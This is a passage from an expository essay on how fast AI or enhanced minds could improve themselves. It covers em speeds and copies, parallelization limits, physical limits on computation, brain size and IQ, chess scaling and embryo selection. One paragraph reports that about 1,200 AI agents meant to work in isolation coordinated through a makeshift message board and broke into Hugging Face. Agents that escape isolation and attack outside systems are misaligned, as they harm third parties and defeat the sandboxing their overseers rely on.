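Over the wide range in between, cost alone doesn't favour any speed, so the choice depends on the em's task. Hanson's blog post *Fast Em Bosses* gives the example of controlling a body. Small bodies move faster and need faster minds, so an em at a thousand times human speed would suit a body about a millimetre tall. Ems who often talk to each other would also want similar speeds. Hanson expects a thousand times human speed to be typical, and managers to be among the faster ems because they could then coordinate more people.

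The number of ems (emulated human minds) depends on wages, because anyone can copy a good worker and profit as long as the copy earns more than its hardware costs. Hanson concludes that competition would push almost all wages to within about a factor of four of that cost. The economy might double every few weeks, mainly because factories could produce workers as quickly as machines. He thinks the speed of the ems would add little to growth, which makes sense if a fast em costs as much as the many slow ones it replaces.

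Hanson also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. That looks doubtful in 2026, when Chan and colleagues say AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years. The argument about cost doesn't depend on this assumption.

### One fast mind or a hundred copies

If the computing power a mind needs is proportional to its speed, the same processors can run one mind at a hundred times human speed or a hundred copies at human speed. Suppose a project consists of 100 weeks of thinking at human speed and nothing else. The fast mind finishes in one week. The copies can match it only if they divide the work perfectly. If 30 weeks of the thinking form a chain in which each step needs the result of the last, the copies take those 30 weeks plus a hundredth of the other 70, or 30.7 weeks. This is Amdahl's law again, with f now the share of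 the work that the copies can divide.

A mind running at a hundred times human speed should never finish a purely mental task later than a hundred copies running at human speed, because it can do each copy's share in turn. It also needs only one set of memories, while the copies need a hundred. But copies can work in places too far apart for one fast mind to attend to without delays, and they stay competitive for longer. Hanson expects an em (a brain emulation) to become too inflexible to compete after a few centuries of experience, which the fast mind would accumulate in a few years. Once the hardware has reached its top speed, adding copies is the only way to get more thinking done.

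Copies may also repeat each other's work. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is not guaranteed in research, because a second copy of the same paper is worth almost nothing. Identical minds are especially likely to duplicate work, since they tend to have the same ideas and blind spots. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but today's AI teams are much less varied.

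Economists usually model duplicated work with an exponent on the number of researchers, so that each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same factor, however large the workforce already is. Trammell finds this implausible for very large workforces. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. At any given time, the tools for dividing work and combining the results limit how many researchers can be useful. Trammell calls these tools "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's system for running teams of AI agents as an example.

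The limit can rise as the tools improve. If it rises as fast as the workforce grows, the conventional forecasts hold. If it rises more slowly, an explosion may still happen but will take longer. If the tools improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation might raise the growth rate without causing it to keep rising.

The AI research workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. An AI model produces about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person one working day, so this capacity would equal 20 million researchers, while leading companies now employ thousands. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way and assume that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson replied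 sceptically to a similar argument about a million first-rate em (brain emulation) researchers.

Software minds have one large advantage over human teams, which is that their skills can be copied instead of taught. An employer can train one em for ten years and then make a million copies that all have the skill, so training costs almost nothing per worker. But what one copy learns afterward doesn't automatically reach the others. Hanson expects ems to do much of their work through short-lived copies that each finish a task and then end. This cuts costs by a factor of two or three but loses whatever the copy learned. AI systems can share more, since new instances can start with the same weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and working notes, and can read each other's code and experiment logs. Trammell thinks this could bring a large but one-time increase in how many researchers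 can usefully work together.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents can already organise themselves in large groups. In 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete security tests in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. But the attack is weak evidence of how much research 1,200 agents can do. Trammell proposes testing this directly by giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed period to work on one problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient. The results would show at what group size extra agents begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools change that size.

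### Energy, heat and the speed of light

Physics limits both the speed and the number of minds. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Sandberg (1999) worked out the limits for "Jupiter brains", computers the size of a planet or larger.

The first limit is energy. Erasing a bit, for example by resetting a memory cell to zero whatever it held before, releases at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Twenty watts, roughly the power a human brain uses, would be enough for about seven billion trillion erasures a second, but the limit still rules out some designs. Sandberg considers a molecular computer with a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, each switching 10¹⁵ times a second. If every switch erased a bit, each cubic centimetre would give off nearly three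 million watts and vaporise.

A computer can avoid most of this energy use by never erasing anything, which would in principle let it run each calculation backwards. Sandberg notes that such reversible computing still needs energy to correct errors and interact with the outside world.

Heat also limits size, because a larger sphere has more volume for each square metre of surface. In a later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg calculates the largest sphere that could cool itself by radiation alone at 3,600 kelvin, the temperature at which he expects molecular matter to melt. Its radius could be at most 29 centimetres at the power density of a computer chip, 100 watts per cubic centimetre, and 2 kilometres at that of a human brain. Pumped coolant and external radiators allow larger machines, but the pipes take up room and lengthen the signal paths.

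For one type of reversible circuit, Sandberg finds that running at 3 per cent of the original speed cuts the heat a thousandfold, so the machine's maximum radius grows from 470 metres to 470 kilometres. The larger machine does about 30 million times as much computing in total, although each part runs more slowly. Where heat is the limit, many slow processors can therefore do more computing in total than a few fast ones.

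Signal delay matters most for a fast mind. Suppose a signal takes 15 milliseconds to cross a brain, which is within the range Sandberg gives for humans. If the mind runs a million times faster and keeps the same ratio of thinking time to signalling time, the crossing can take at most 15 nanoseconds. Light travels about 4.5 metres in that time, so the mind can be no wider than that. The maximum width is inversely proportional to the speed-up, so it is 4.5 kilometres for a thousandfold increase and 4.5 millimetres for a billionfold one. If signals travel at half the speed of light, as on a circuit board, these widths halve.

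Hanson calculates that ems at a thousand times human speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they are within 15 kilometres of each other. A signal takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel that distance and back, which feels to them like a tenth of a second.

A mind can exceed these widths if its parts don't have to wait for one another. To measure the delay, Sandberg divides the time a signal takes to cross the system by the time one processing step takes. For the human brain the ratio is about 1. He points out that people react quickly even though the brain as a whole is slow, because fast lower-level systems handle most perception and movement, and the slower higher levels act only when necessary. A much larger mind might add more levels, each slower than the one below, though this is conjecture. Such a mind would lose some speed at the top level, where it acts as a whole.

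His example "Zeus" is a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth, close to the largest size at which such a solid could bear its own weight. The processors form a layer only 1,350 metres thick, and the wiring between them takes up about 2,200 times as much space as they do. Zeus could perform up to 10⁴⁹ operations a second, but at its working temperature of 4 kelvin it could get rid of the heat from only one bit erasure for every 40 quadrillion operations. A message would take tens of billions of processing steps to reach a distant part, so the parts would have to do nearly all their thinking separately, and Zeus would face much the same coordination problems as a population of copies.

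## What a larger or better mind gains

Minds can become larger or better, as well as faster or more numerous. Size and quality usually change together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Human evolution, differences between living people and the history of computer chess offer some evidence.

### Brain growth in human evolution

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky doubts that size explains most of the difference in ability. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. *Australopithecus*, an early member of the human line, had a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's. If enlarging that brain had been enough to produce a human mind, the change would probably have taken much less time than it did. He infers that most of the gain came from better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information.

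The fourfold growth in brain size is still informative, because it shows that the large step from *Australopithecus* to modern humans needed little extra hardware. This weakens a common argument against an intelligence explosion, that each equal step in intelligence requires multiplying the computing power.

Yudkowsky's main argument starts from the brain's use of about 20 per cent of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to the immune system, for example. A mutation might let the brain do the same work on 19 per cent. If further thinking were of little use, natural selection should then favour a smaller brain that does the same work with less energy. But if further thinking is useful enough, selection can favour a larger brain that uses more energy in total. Economists call the equivalent effect in markets the Jevons paradox. When light becomes cheaper, for example, people who have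 been short of it can buy so much more that their total spending rises. Hominid brains grew as their algorithms improved, so Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms raised the marginal return on brain tissue, which is the benefit of adding a little more.

A larger brain brings an evolutionary benefit only if the extra tissue improves thinking and better thinking helps its owner reproduce. Neither effect can have been close to zero while brains were growing, but Yudkowsky concedes that very little can be inferred from this about how large the effects were. It also doesn't show that a larger brain with the same algorithms would bring rising returns. Brain growth also seems to have stopped. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people have today, which suggests that there has been no strong selection for size in recent evolutionary history, perhaps partly because babies with large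 heads are difficult to deliver.

Size and quality can also make each other more valuable. An innovation that costs $1 million and improves every process by 1 per cent is a bad investment for a $10 million company but a good one for a $1 billion company. Similarly, a better algorithm is worth more in a larger brain. Yudkowsky thinks this feedback may have contributed to hominid brain growth. He adds that a large increase in hardware might move an AI design from fading returns to sustained self-improvement, but he sees no way to estimate how likely that is.

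### Selection, culture and luck

The timing of human evolution gives a second argument. Yudkowsky puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. If improvements had become much harder to find, the second interval should have been far longer than the first, unless it produced much less improvement. He judges from brain sizes, tools, campfires and the shape of the throat that progress was steady or slightly accelerating. But this judgement is largely an impression, because he has no unit for measuring cognitive improvement.

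Selection pressure may also have changed. Once hominids competed mainly by outwitting one another, natural selection would have acted more strongly on their brains. If it took a thousand times the pressure to keep progress steady, returns were in fact falling steeply. Yudkowsky accepts that the pressure probably rose, so he does not claim that improvements became easier. But he thinks population genetics rules out a steep fall. A mutation that raises its bearer's reproductive success by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and the spread takes about

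2 × ln(N) ÷ s generations

where N is the size of the population. With an advantage of 3 per cent in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6 per cent and the spread takes 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3 per cent, the chance is 0.6 per cent and the spread takes about 8,750 generations. If useful mutations had brought only tiny advantages, brains would hardly have evolved at all.

This argument has a gap. The formula limits how small a mutation's reproductive advantage can be, but the question is how much the mutation improves thinking. If everyone wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest, someone with a slightly better mind can leave many more descendants. Yudkowsky allows for this in sexual selection, but it applies to any contest where a small lead wins most of the prize. Each mutation could therefore have improved thinking less than the one before, as long as competition kept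 the reproductive rewards high.

Another possible explanation of human success is culture. Humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees, including landing on the Moon, but they are also far more numerous and can pass on what they learn. The more of this difference we attribute to language, writing and population size, the less we can attribute to the individual brain. If much of the gain came when our ancestors first became able to accumulate knowledge, and that could happen only once, even better brains might not bring another gain as large.

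Yudkowsky replies that sharing knowledge requires minds that can understand it. Chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never grasp linear algebra. He adds that people may have barely crossed the threshold for sharing knowledge, since they can't copy a complete skill from one head to another as software can. But he admits that the first small amount of sharing might bring most of the benefit. The cultural explanation does seem to weaken the case for a single enhanced person, who would still depend on everyone else's knowledge, but it is less of a problem for AI systems that can share what they learn.

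Evolution may also have produced intelligence on Earth by luck. Only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone to study the question, so we would see that it evolved here even if this was very improbable. Yudkowsky compares this to lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, some of which take ten hours on average and others a hundred. The few who succeed will have spent about as long on the ten-hour locks as on the hundred-hour ones, so their times don't show which locks were harder. By this reasoning, very improbable steps should be spread out over the whole history of life. He thinks the few million years since *Australopithecus* are too short to contain one, so evolution's progress in that period was probably about as hard as it looks.

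### Brain size and test scores

Brain scans let researchers compare brain size and intelligence in living people. They usually measure the relationship by its correlation, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together in a straight line. The first study to use magnetic resonance imaging, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and intelligence in 40 students. Later studies with larger samples have found much lower correlations.

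Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 194 samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. When they repeated the analysis with many other reasonable choices about which studies to include and how to combine them, the results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, with most between about 0.20 and 0.26. Several of their checks suggested that selective publication had inflated the figure somewhat. With a correlation of 0.24, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average (larger than about 84 per cent of brains) would score on average 3.6 IQ points above the mean, and brain volume would account for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

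Researchers can avoid selective publication by registering their analysis in advance. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, did this in a study of 13,608 British adults over the age of 40, whose brain scans came from UK Biobank, a long-term health study. They allowed for sex, age, height and genetic ancestry, and found these relationships:

| Measure | Correlation with brain volume | Average difference per extra 100 cm³ |
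|---|---|---|
| Reasoning test | 0.19 | 0.14 standard deviations, or about 2 IQ points |
| Education | 0.12 | 0.4 years of schooling |

The reasoning test had only 13 questions and a two-minute limit, so it measured ability imprecisely. Nave and colleagues estimate that a perfectly reliable test would raise the first correlation to as much as 0.25. That is close to the 0.276 that *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* cites for 18,426 UK Biobank participants, so the relationship is well established but weak.

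The same data show that brain size is a limited guide to cognitive performance. Men have larger brains than women on average, but Nave and colleagues found only small differences between the sexes on the cognitive tests. They suggest that other features, such as women's thicker cortex (the brain's outer layer), may compensate for the difference in size.

At roughly 2 IQ points per 100 cm³, having a brain 1,000 cm³ smaller than average would lower a person's IQ by about 20 points, and most people would still be able to talk and learn to read. A chimpanzee's brain is smaller than ours by roughly that amount, and no chimpanzee can do either. Differences in brain size between people are therefore a poor guide to what changed between the species, which fits Yudkowsky's view that most of the change was in algorithms.

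### Why comparing people does not measure enhancement

A treatment that only enlarged the brain might raise test scores less than the correlation between brain volume and scores suggests. Good childhood nutrition could improve both brain volume and scores, and some genes influence both. Nave and colleagues add that using the brain may change its anatomy, so causation may run partly in the other direction.

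The correlation could also understate what an enhancement would achieve, because a designer could add tissue where it helped most and change the wiring to suit. Natural variation in total brain volume does not test such changes, and it cannot show what a much larger brain would do. In the study by Nave and colleagues, the relationship became weaker or disappeared among people with extremely small or large brains. Yudkowsky concludes from natural variation only that a brain 25 per cent larger does not automatically produce superintelligence, since some people already have brains that large.

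The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971, has followed people who scored in about the top 1 per cent for mathematical reasoning as young teenagers. Within that group, those with the highest scores later earned more doctorates and patents, and published more research, than those with the lowest. This is evidence against the idea that extra ability stops mattering above some threshold.

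Raising one person's score might not bring the same success, because high scorers may also differ in their interests, their schooling and the encouragement they receive. Part of their success also comes from outdoing competitors. A more able candidate can win a university's only open post, but making every candidate more able does not create a second post. For a mind that wants to improve itself, the relevant gain is additional discoveries, which counts of degrees and jobs measure poorly.

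Measuring the effect of intelligence directly would require changing the ability of some people, leaving a comparable group alone and comparing what the two groups achieved. Nobody has done this with a large increase in human intelligence, but the experiment is easy to do with software.

### What chess programs gained

Chess programmers can separate the effect of faster hardware from that of better algorithms by running the same program on a faster computer, or a new program on the same computer. They have long used a rule of thumb that doubling computing power adds roughly 50 to 70 Elo points. The gain varies between programs and tends to shrink at high speeds, partly because strong programs draw more often.

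Since 400 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by ten, the 60 points gained from doubling computing power multiply them by about 1.41, the square root of 2. The odds therefore rise with the square root of computing power, an elasticity of about one half. A program needs four times the computing power to double its odds against the same opponent.

Better algorithms also brought large gains. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov examined perhaps two, yet the match was close, so his skill at recognising which moves to consider made up for nearly all the difference. About a decade later, running on a computer that performed 2.8 billion basic operations a second, the program Deep Rybka 3 was far stronger than Kasparov, according to Yudkowsky. Examining one position takes many such operations, so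 Rybka must have examined far fewer positions than Deep Blue. Its better selection of positions more than made up for the weaker hardware.

The overall progress is hard to divide neatly between hardware and software, because programmers design algorithms for the computers they have. A method that helps only in a deep search is useless on a slow machine. But an improvement in software can be measured by how much extra hardware it replaces. If a new program gains 120 points on the same computer, the improvement equals about two doublings of computing power.

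Chess also offers an example of quality beating numbers. Kasparov won a game against "The World", a large team that discussed its moves online. Yudkowsky estimates that the team had ten thousand times as many synapses (connections between brain cells) as Kasparov. But Kasparov was reading the team's forum during the game, and Yudkowsky concedes that this weakens the evidence substantially. Chess is also unusually well defined, with fixed rules and a clear result, so its rates of return may not apply to research.

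### How the choice of scale changes the answer

Whether chess programs show diminishing returns depends on whether you measure Elo or playing strength, because Elo is a logarithmic scale of strength. Ord explains that strength is defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths.

The table follows one program as its computing power grows tenfold at each step. It assumes 60 points per doubling and no draws, and the opponent is the program as it was at the start.

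| Computing power | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 100 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

All three columns describe the same games. If each step takes the same time, Elo rises linearly, the odds of winning rise exponentially, and the chance of winning barely rises.

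On all three scales, each extra processor adds less than the one before, but this too depends on the choice of scale. The cube of the odds would rank the programs in the same order, but it would rise in proportion to computing power raised to the power of 1.5, so each extra processor would add more than the last. The odds are easier to interpret than their cube, but that does not make them the right measure of intelligence. Ord points out that even if researchers agreed on how to rank all AI systems, they would still have to decide what numbers to attach to the ranks.

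The choice of scale affects both sides of the argument about self-improvement. Thorstad's objection that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains relies on particular scales, such as Elo. Yudkowsky's claim that human evolution shows no diminishing returns needs a scale for hominid intelligence, which nobody has.

Some conclusions hold on any scale that keeps the ranking the same:

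- One system is more capable than another, as Rybka was than Deep Blue.
- More of an input still helps. The finding that achievement keeps rising within the top 1 per cent is of this kind, and so is the finding that faster hardware improves chess programs.
- One improvement can replace a certain amount of another. If a new algorithm matches the old one with a quarter of the computing power, it saves two doublings however we measure playing strength.

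Ord's general rule is that growth that is singular in one measure is also singular in another if neither measure can grow without limit unless the other does too. Elo and odds meet this condition, but the chance of winning does not. Even under this condition, growth that is merely faster than exponential in one measure need not be so in the other. For example, e^(t²), where t is time, grows faster than any exponential, but its logarithm grows only as t². Ord's rule is also of limited practical use, since he shows that we can't tell from returns over a finite period whether growth will become singular.

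A study of cognitive reinvestment can avoid part of the problem by measuring time instead of intelligence. If an improvement cuts the time a mind needs for a piece of research from ten weeks to five, the mind has become twice as fast at that work, whatever scale we use for its intelligence. This speedup may differ between tasks, though, and it is undefined for tasks the mind could not do before.

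## Enhancing human minds across generations

People can enhance their own minds in a loop. A treatment raises the ability of some people, some of them become researchers, and some of their research improves the treatment for those born later. Each step loses some of the gain, and each cycle takes decades.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fertility treatment produces 100,000 enhanced children. If one in 200 becomes a scientist, and one in 100 of those scientists works on human enhancement, the field gains five enhanced researchers. If they would have chosen the same career without the treatment, it adds only their extra productivity. If each is 10 per cent more productive, that is the work of half a researcher. In a field of 5,000 people, it raises the total effort by 0.01 per cent.

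The loop could be stronger than this, because a discovery made once can benefit every later patient. A small rise in average IQ also greatly increases the share of very high scorers. If the spread of scores stays the same, raising the average from 100 to 107 roughly quadruples the share of people above 145, from 0.14 to 0.57 per cent. If progress depends mainly on such people, an average gain of a few points could matter a good deal, though the link between high scores and achievement doesn't prove that raising scores would increase achievement.

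### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually yields several embryos at once. To choose among them by expected intelligence, a laboratory takes a few cells from each and reads the DNA at many points where people differ. It then calculates a polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each x is the number of copies of a variant that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), and each w is that variant's estimated effect. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of adults. The clinic implants the embryo with the highest score. This doesn't change any DNA, and the parents could have had the same child by chance.

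The average gain depends on how many embryos there are and how good the score is. Let R² be the share of IQ differences in the population that the score explains, leaving out anything that comes from differences between families. Siblings vary genetically only half as much as the population does, so

average gain = m × 15 × √(R² ÷ 2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and m is how many standard deviations the best embryo typically lies above the average one. The value of m is 0.56 with two embryos, 1.16 with five, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred. The table gives the result in IQ points.

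| Share of IQ differences explained | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| 14% | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 19% | 2.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Published estimates differ mainly in which row they use. Shulman and Bostrom (2014) assumed in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* that the predicted IQs of sibling embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which corresponds to the bottom row. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, reports a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten. No score available in 2014 was nearly accurate enough to produce that standard deviation, so the 11.5-point gain is what a much better score might achieve.

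Karavani and colleagues (2019) used the weak scores available at the time. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that they found a gain of about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten, which is close to the top row. They also checked their calculations against data from large families.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay, puts the limit on the IQ gain from choosing among ten embryos at about 6 points. It relies on a large sibling study, which found that common genetic variants explain about 14 per cent of IQ differences within families. According to the essay, one person's results on two tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. That is a fair warning about any single child, but over a large group the test noise would average out and a real 6-point gain would remain.

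Extra embryos bring steeply diminishing returns. The same essay calculates that selecting for education among ten embryos could add about ten months of schooling, but that another ten months would take a thousand embryos. After a hundred embryos, the next has only about a one in a hundred chance of being the best so far, and even if it is, the improvement is usually small.

Real clinics typically have only about five embryos to choose from, and they lose some of those. The best may not survive freezing, and the second best may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, modelled these losses for two groups of IVF patients. Without the losses, using the best score available in 2016 to choose among ten embryos would gain about 3 points. With them, the gain was 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

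### What companies sell and what others have found

Nucleus Genomics, an American company, announced a $5,999 embryo service in June 2025, which Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* criticised as more hype than science. In September 2026 the company introduced a new model and advertised a difference of 14 IQ points. According to Freedom Bunker, this is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who don't select get an average embryo, so the gain from selecting is half the gap, or about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five.

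Those figures match the 19 per cent row of the table, and the company does put its score's accuracy between siblings at about 19 per cent. But that estimate comes from the company's own white paper. The company tested the score on about 40,000 siblings in UK Biobank, using the short reasoning test from Nave and colleagues' study of brain size, and adjusted the result upwards to allow for the test's unreliability. This standard adjustment may explain much of the gap between 19 per cent and the essay's limit of 14. All the siblings were of European ancestry, though, and polygenic scores usually predict less well in other groups.

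Comparing siblings matters because a score can reflect advantages that whole families share, such as educated parents, and embryos from the same couple don't differ in those. An independent study, *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence*, examined this problem from childhood to early adulthood. About half of the intelligence scores' predictive power came from differences between families, which don't help in choosing an embryo. Scores for height and body mass index lost less predictive power when siblings were compared.

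In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that polygenic embryo screening was unproven and that clinics should not use it yet. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, an advertising watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. With ten embryos, selecting by a score that explains 19 per cent of the differences in IQ will usually miss the one that would have had the highest IQ, but it could still raise IQ on average.

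Stein (2026) reported for NPR, in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, that Herasight, a competitor of Nucleus, also screens embryos for IQ. But no company can yet show how the selected children turned out. The first baby selected with a polygenic score was born in mid-2020, so no such child was older than six when Nucleus made its claim. All the estimates come from people who were not selected as embryos.

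It is also unclear how well gains would add up over generations. The essay cites a study of UK Biobank families in which variants that seemed to raise their carriers' IQ tended to go with lower IQ in the carriers' children, apart from what the children inherited (a correlation of −0.59). If the effect is real, part of one generation's gain could disappear in the next. According to the essay, it is more likely that researchers don't yet understand what the scores measure.

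Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They thought large effects could accumulate over several generations, or much sooner if laboratories learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells.

### Several generations in a laboratory

The faster method is iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in 2009. A laboratory would choose the embryos with the best scores, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. It would then repeat the process, and only embryos from the last round would become children. Shulman and Bostrom allowed six months or less for the eggs and sperm to mature. If each round took six months and added five IQ points, twelve rounds would add 60 points in six years.

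The gains would probably shrink, because selection uses up the variation among the original donors. The effects of moving so far from the normal range are also unknown. A score that predicts small differences between ordinary people may fail for a combination of variants that no living person has. Since IQ only ranks people, "60 points more" has no clear meaning for someone who would already outscore everyone else.

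Iterated embryo selection depends on making eggs and sperm from stem cells, which nobody can yet do in humans. The reference page *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first live birth from such eggs or sperm. A programme of repeated selection would need further breakthroughs, and *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives a guess of $1 million to $100 million for its cost. To avoid inbreeding, the laboratory would need many donors, which would leave the children less closely related to the parents who raise them. In surveys, only 13 to 28 per cent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom noted that IVF was similarly unpopular until the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

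Making eggs from stem cells would also allow a simpler plan, in which a couple chooses once among hundreds of embryos. The cost-benefit analysis estimates that this could add 15 to 30 IQ points, or one to two standard deviations.

MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) suggested that iterated selection might be the only form of intelligence amplification, apart from brain emulation, with very large effects on human intelligence. But it would speed up only part of the human loop. Because embryos can't do research, all twelve rounds would rely on the same score and laboratory methods. Any mistake in the score would build up from round to round, and nobody would find out until the children were old enough to test. The first contribution from an enhanced researcher would still be decades away.

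### Editing, drugs and implants

Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA. It wouldn't require many embryos, and it could add variants that neither parent carries. The main obstacle is that researchers don't know most of the variants that cause differences in intelligence. A polygenic score can use markers, which are variants that tend to occur near the causal ones, but editing a marker would do nothing. Each edit would add little and could damage the genome elsewhere. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants, and present methods can make only a few edits safely. Nobody has publicly reported editing a human embryo to raise intelligence, so the effect hasn't been measured.

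Building a whole genome from scratch would remove the limit on edits. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that this would cost about $1 billion and is more than 15 years away.

Drugs act on people who are already adults. Caffeine and modafinil keep people awake, while methylphenidate and amphetamine help them concentrate on one task. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) describe a trade-off between this improved concentration and relaxed, wandering thought and awareness of one's surroundings. They also cite experiments in which raising blood glucose improved people's performance on demanding mental tasks. Helping a tired researcher stay alert is useful, but it is different from enabling them to solve harder problems than they could when rested.

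A drug works within hours, so its cycle is short, but its gains don't accumulate because the effect wears off and the next dose only restores it. Returns would compound only if each drug helped researchers find a better one.

Brain-computer interfaces might one day connect the brain to extra memory or processing. *SRG 4*, a reading guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, lists them as a possible route to superintelligence. Experimental implants have let some paralysed people control a computer, which restores a lost ability. Nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person better at reasoning, and for most purposes a healthy person can already use a computer through a screen and keyboard.

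### Why evolution has not already done it

If a simple change would make people cleverer, natural selection has had a long time to find it. Bostrom and Sandberg first developed this objection into a test in *The Wisdom of Nature* in 2009. The test is to ask why, if an intervention would be beneficial, we have not already evolved that way. If there is no good answer, the intervention probably has a hidden drawback. The 2021 version of the test gives three kinds of answer that would mean an enhancement can still work.

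Some of the trade-offs that shaped the human brain have changed. Plentiful food makes it easier to fuel a large brain, which uses about 60 per cent of a newborn's energy, and caesarean sections have made difficult births less dangerous. The best balance between concentration and vigilance may have changed too. Hunter-gatherers had to watch for predators, whereas an office worker may need to look at a spreadsheet for hours, so a drug that increases concentration at some loss of vigilance could now be beneficial overall.

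Evolution may also have been unable to produce an improvement. It could hardly have grown silicon chips in the brain, for example. It can get stuck when a trait needs several changes at once and each change alone does harm, whereas an engineer can plan and make them all together. Evolution is also slow, because a mutation with a small advantage needs thousands of generations to spread.

The third answer is that people want something different from what evolution favours. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving descendants, but people also value mathematics, music and long memories. Contraception is the clearest example, since it gives people something they want by reducing the number of descendants they have.

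These answers only remove an objection, and each treatment still has to succeed in trials. A brain implant passes the test easily because evolution had no access to electronics, but it may still not work. Modafinil does less well because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, sleep does more than save energy. Scientists don't fully understand its other functions, so plentiful food may not make it safe to sleep less.

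This objection applies only weakly to choosing one embryo from ten, because ordinary reproduction produced each embryo's combination of genetic variants. It becomes stronger with every round of iterated selection. After a dozen rounds, the embryos could carry combinations that have never undergone natural selection, and some variants may be harmful only when many of them occur together.

### The cost of a 25-year cycle

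Even if every treatment worked, human enhancement would compound slowly. If each cycle of enhancement made researchers a fixed percentage faster at their work, a 25-year cycle would compound that gain 4 times in a century, and a one-year cycle 100 times.

| Gain per cycle | Speed after a century, 25-year cycle | Speed after a century, one-year cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04 times | 2.7 times |
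| 5% | 1.22 times | 131 times |
| 10% | 1.46 times | 13,781 times |

To match the one-year loop with a 5 per cent gain per cycle, each human generation would have to work about 3.4 times as fast as its parents. The comparison assumes the same gain in every cycle, which is a more generous assumption over 100 cycles than over four.

Twenty-five years may also be too short for people. A child conceived in 2026 would probably finish a doctorate in the 2050s, and any improvement they found would need years of trials before a clinic could offer it. Shorter training or earlier careers could save some of that time, but growing up would still take most of it.

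Meanwhile, enhancement methods are improving without help from enhanced people. If Nucleus's figures are right, the expected gain from choosing among five embryos doubled between 2019 and 2026. While the oldest children selected this way were still learning to read, unenhanced researchers achieved that improvement with larger genetic databases and better statistics.

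## The condition under which gains compound

The comparison between a 25-year cycle and a one-year cycle assumed that every cycle brings the same percentage gain. But gains compound only if a mind's ability to do research grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding further improvements. Economists have an equation for comparing the two.

### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 as a model of technological progress in general:

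dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

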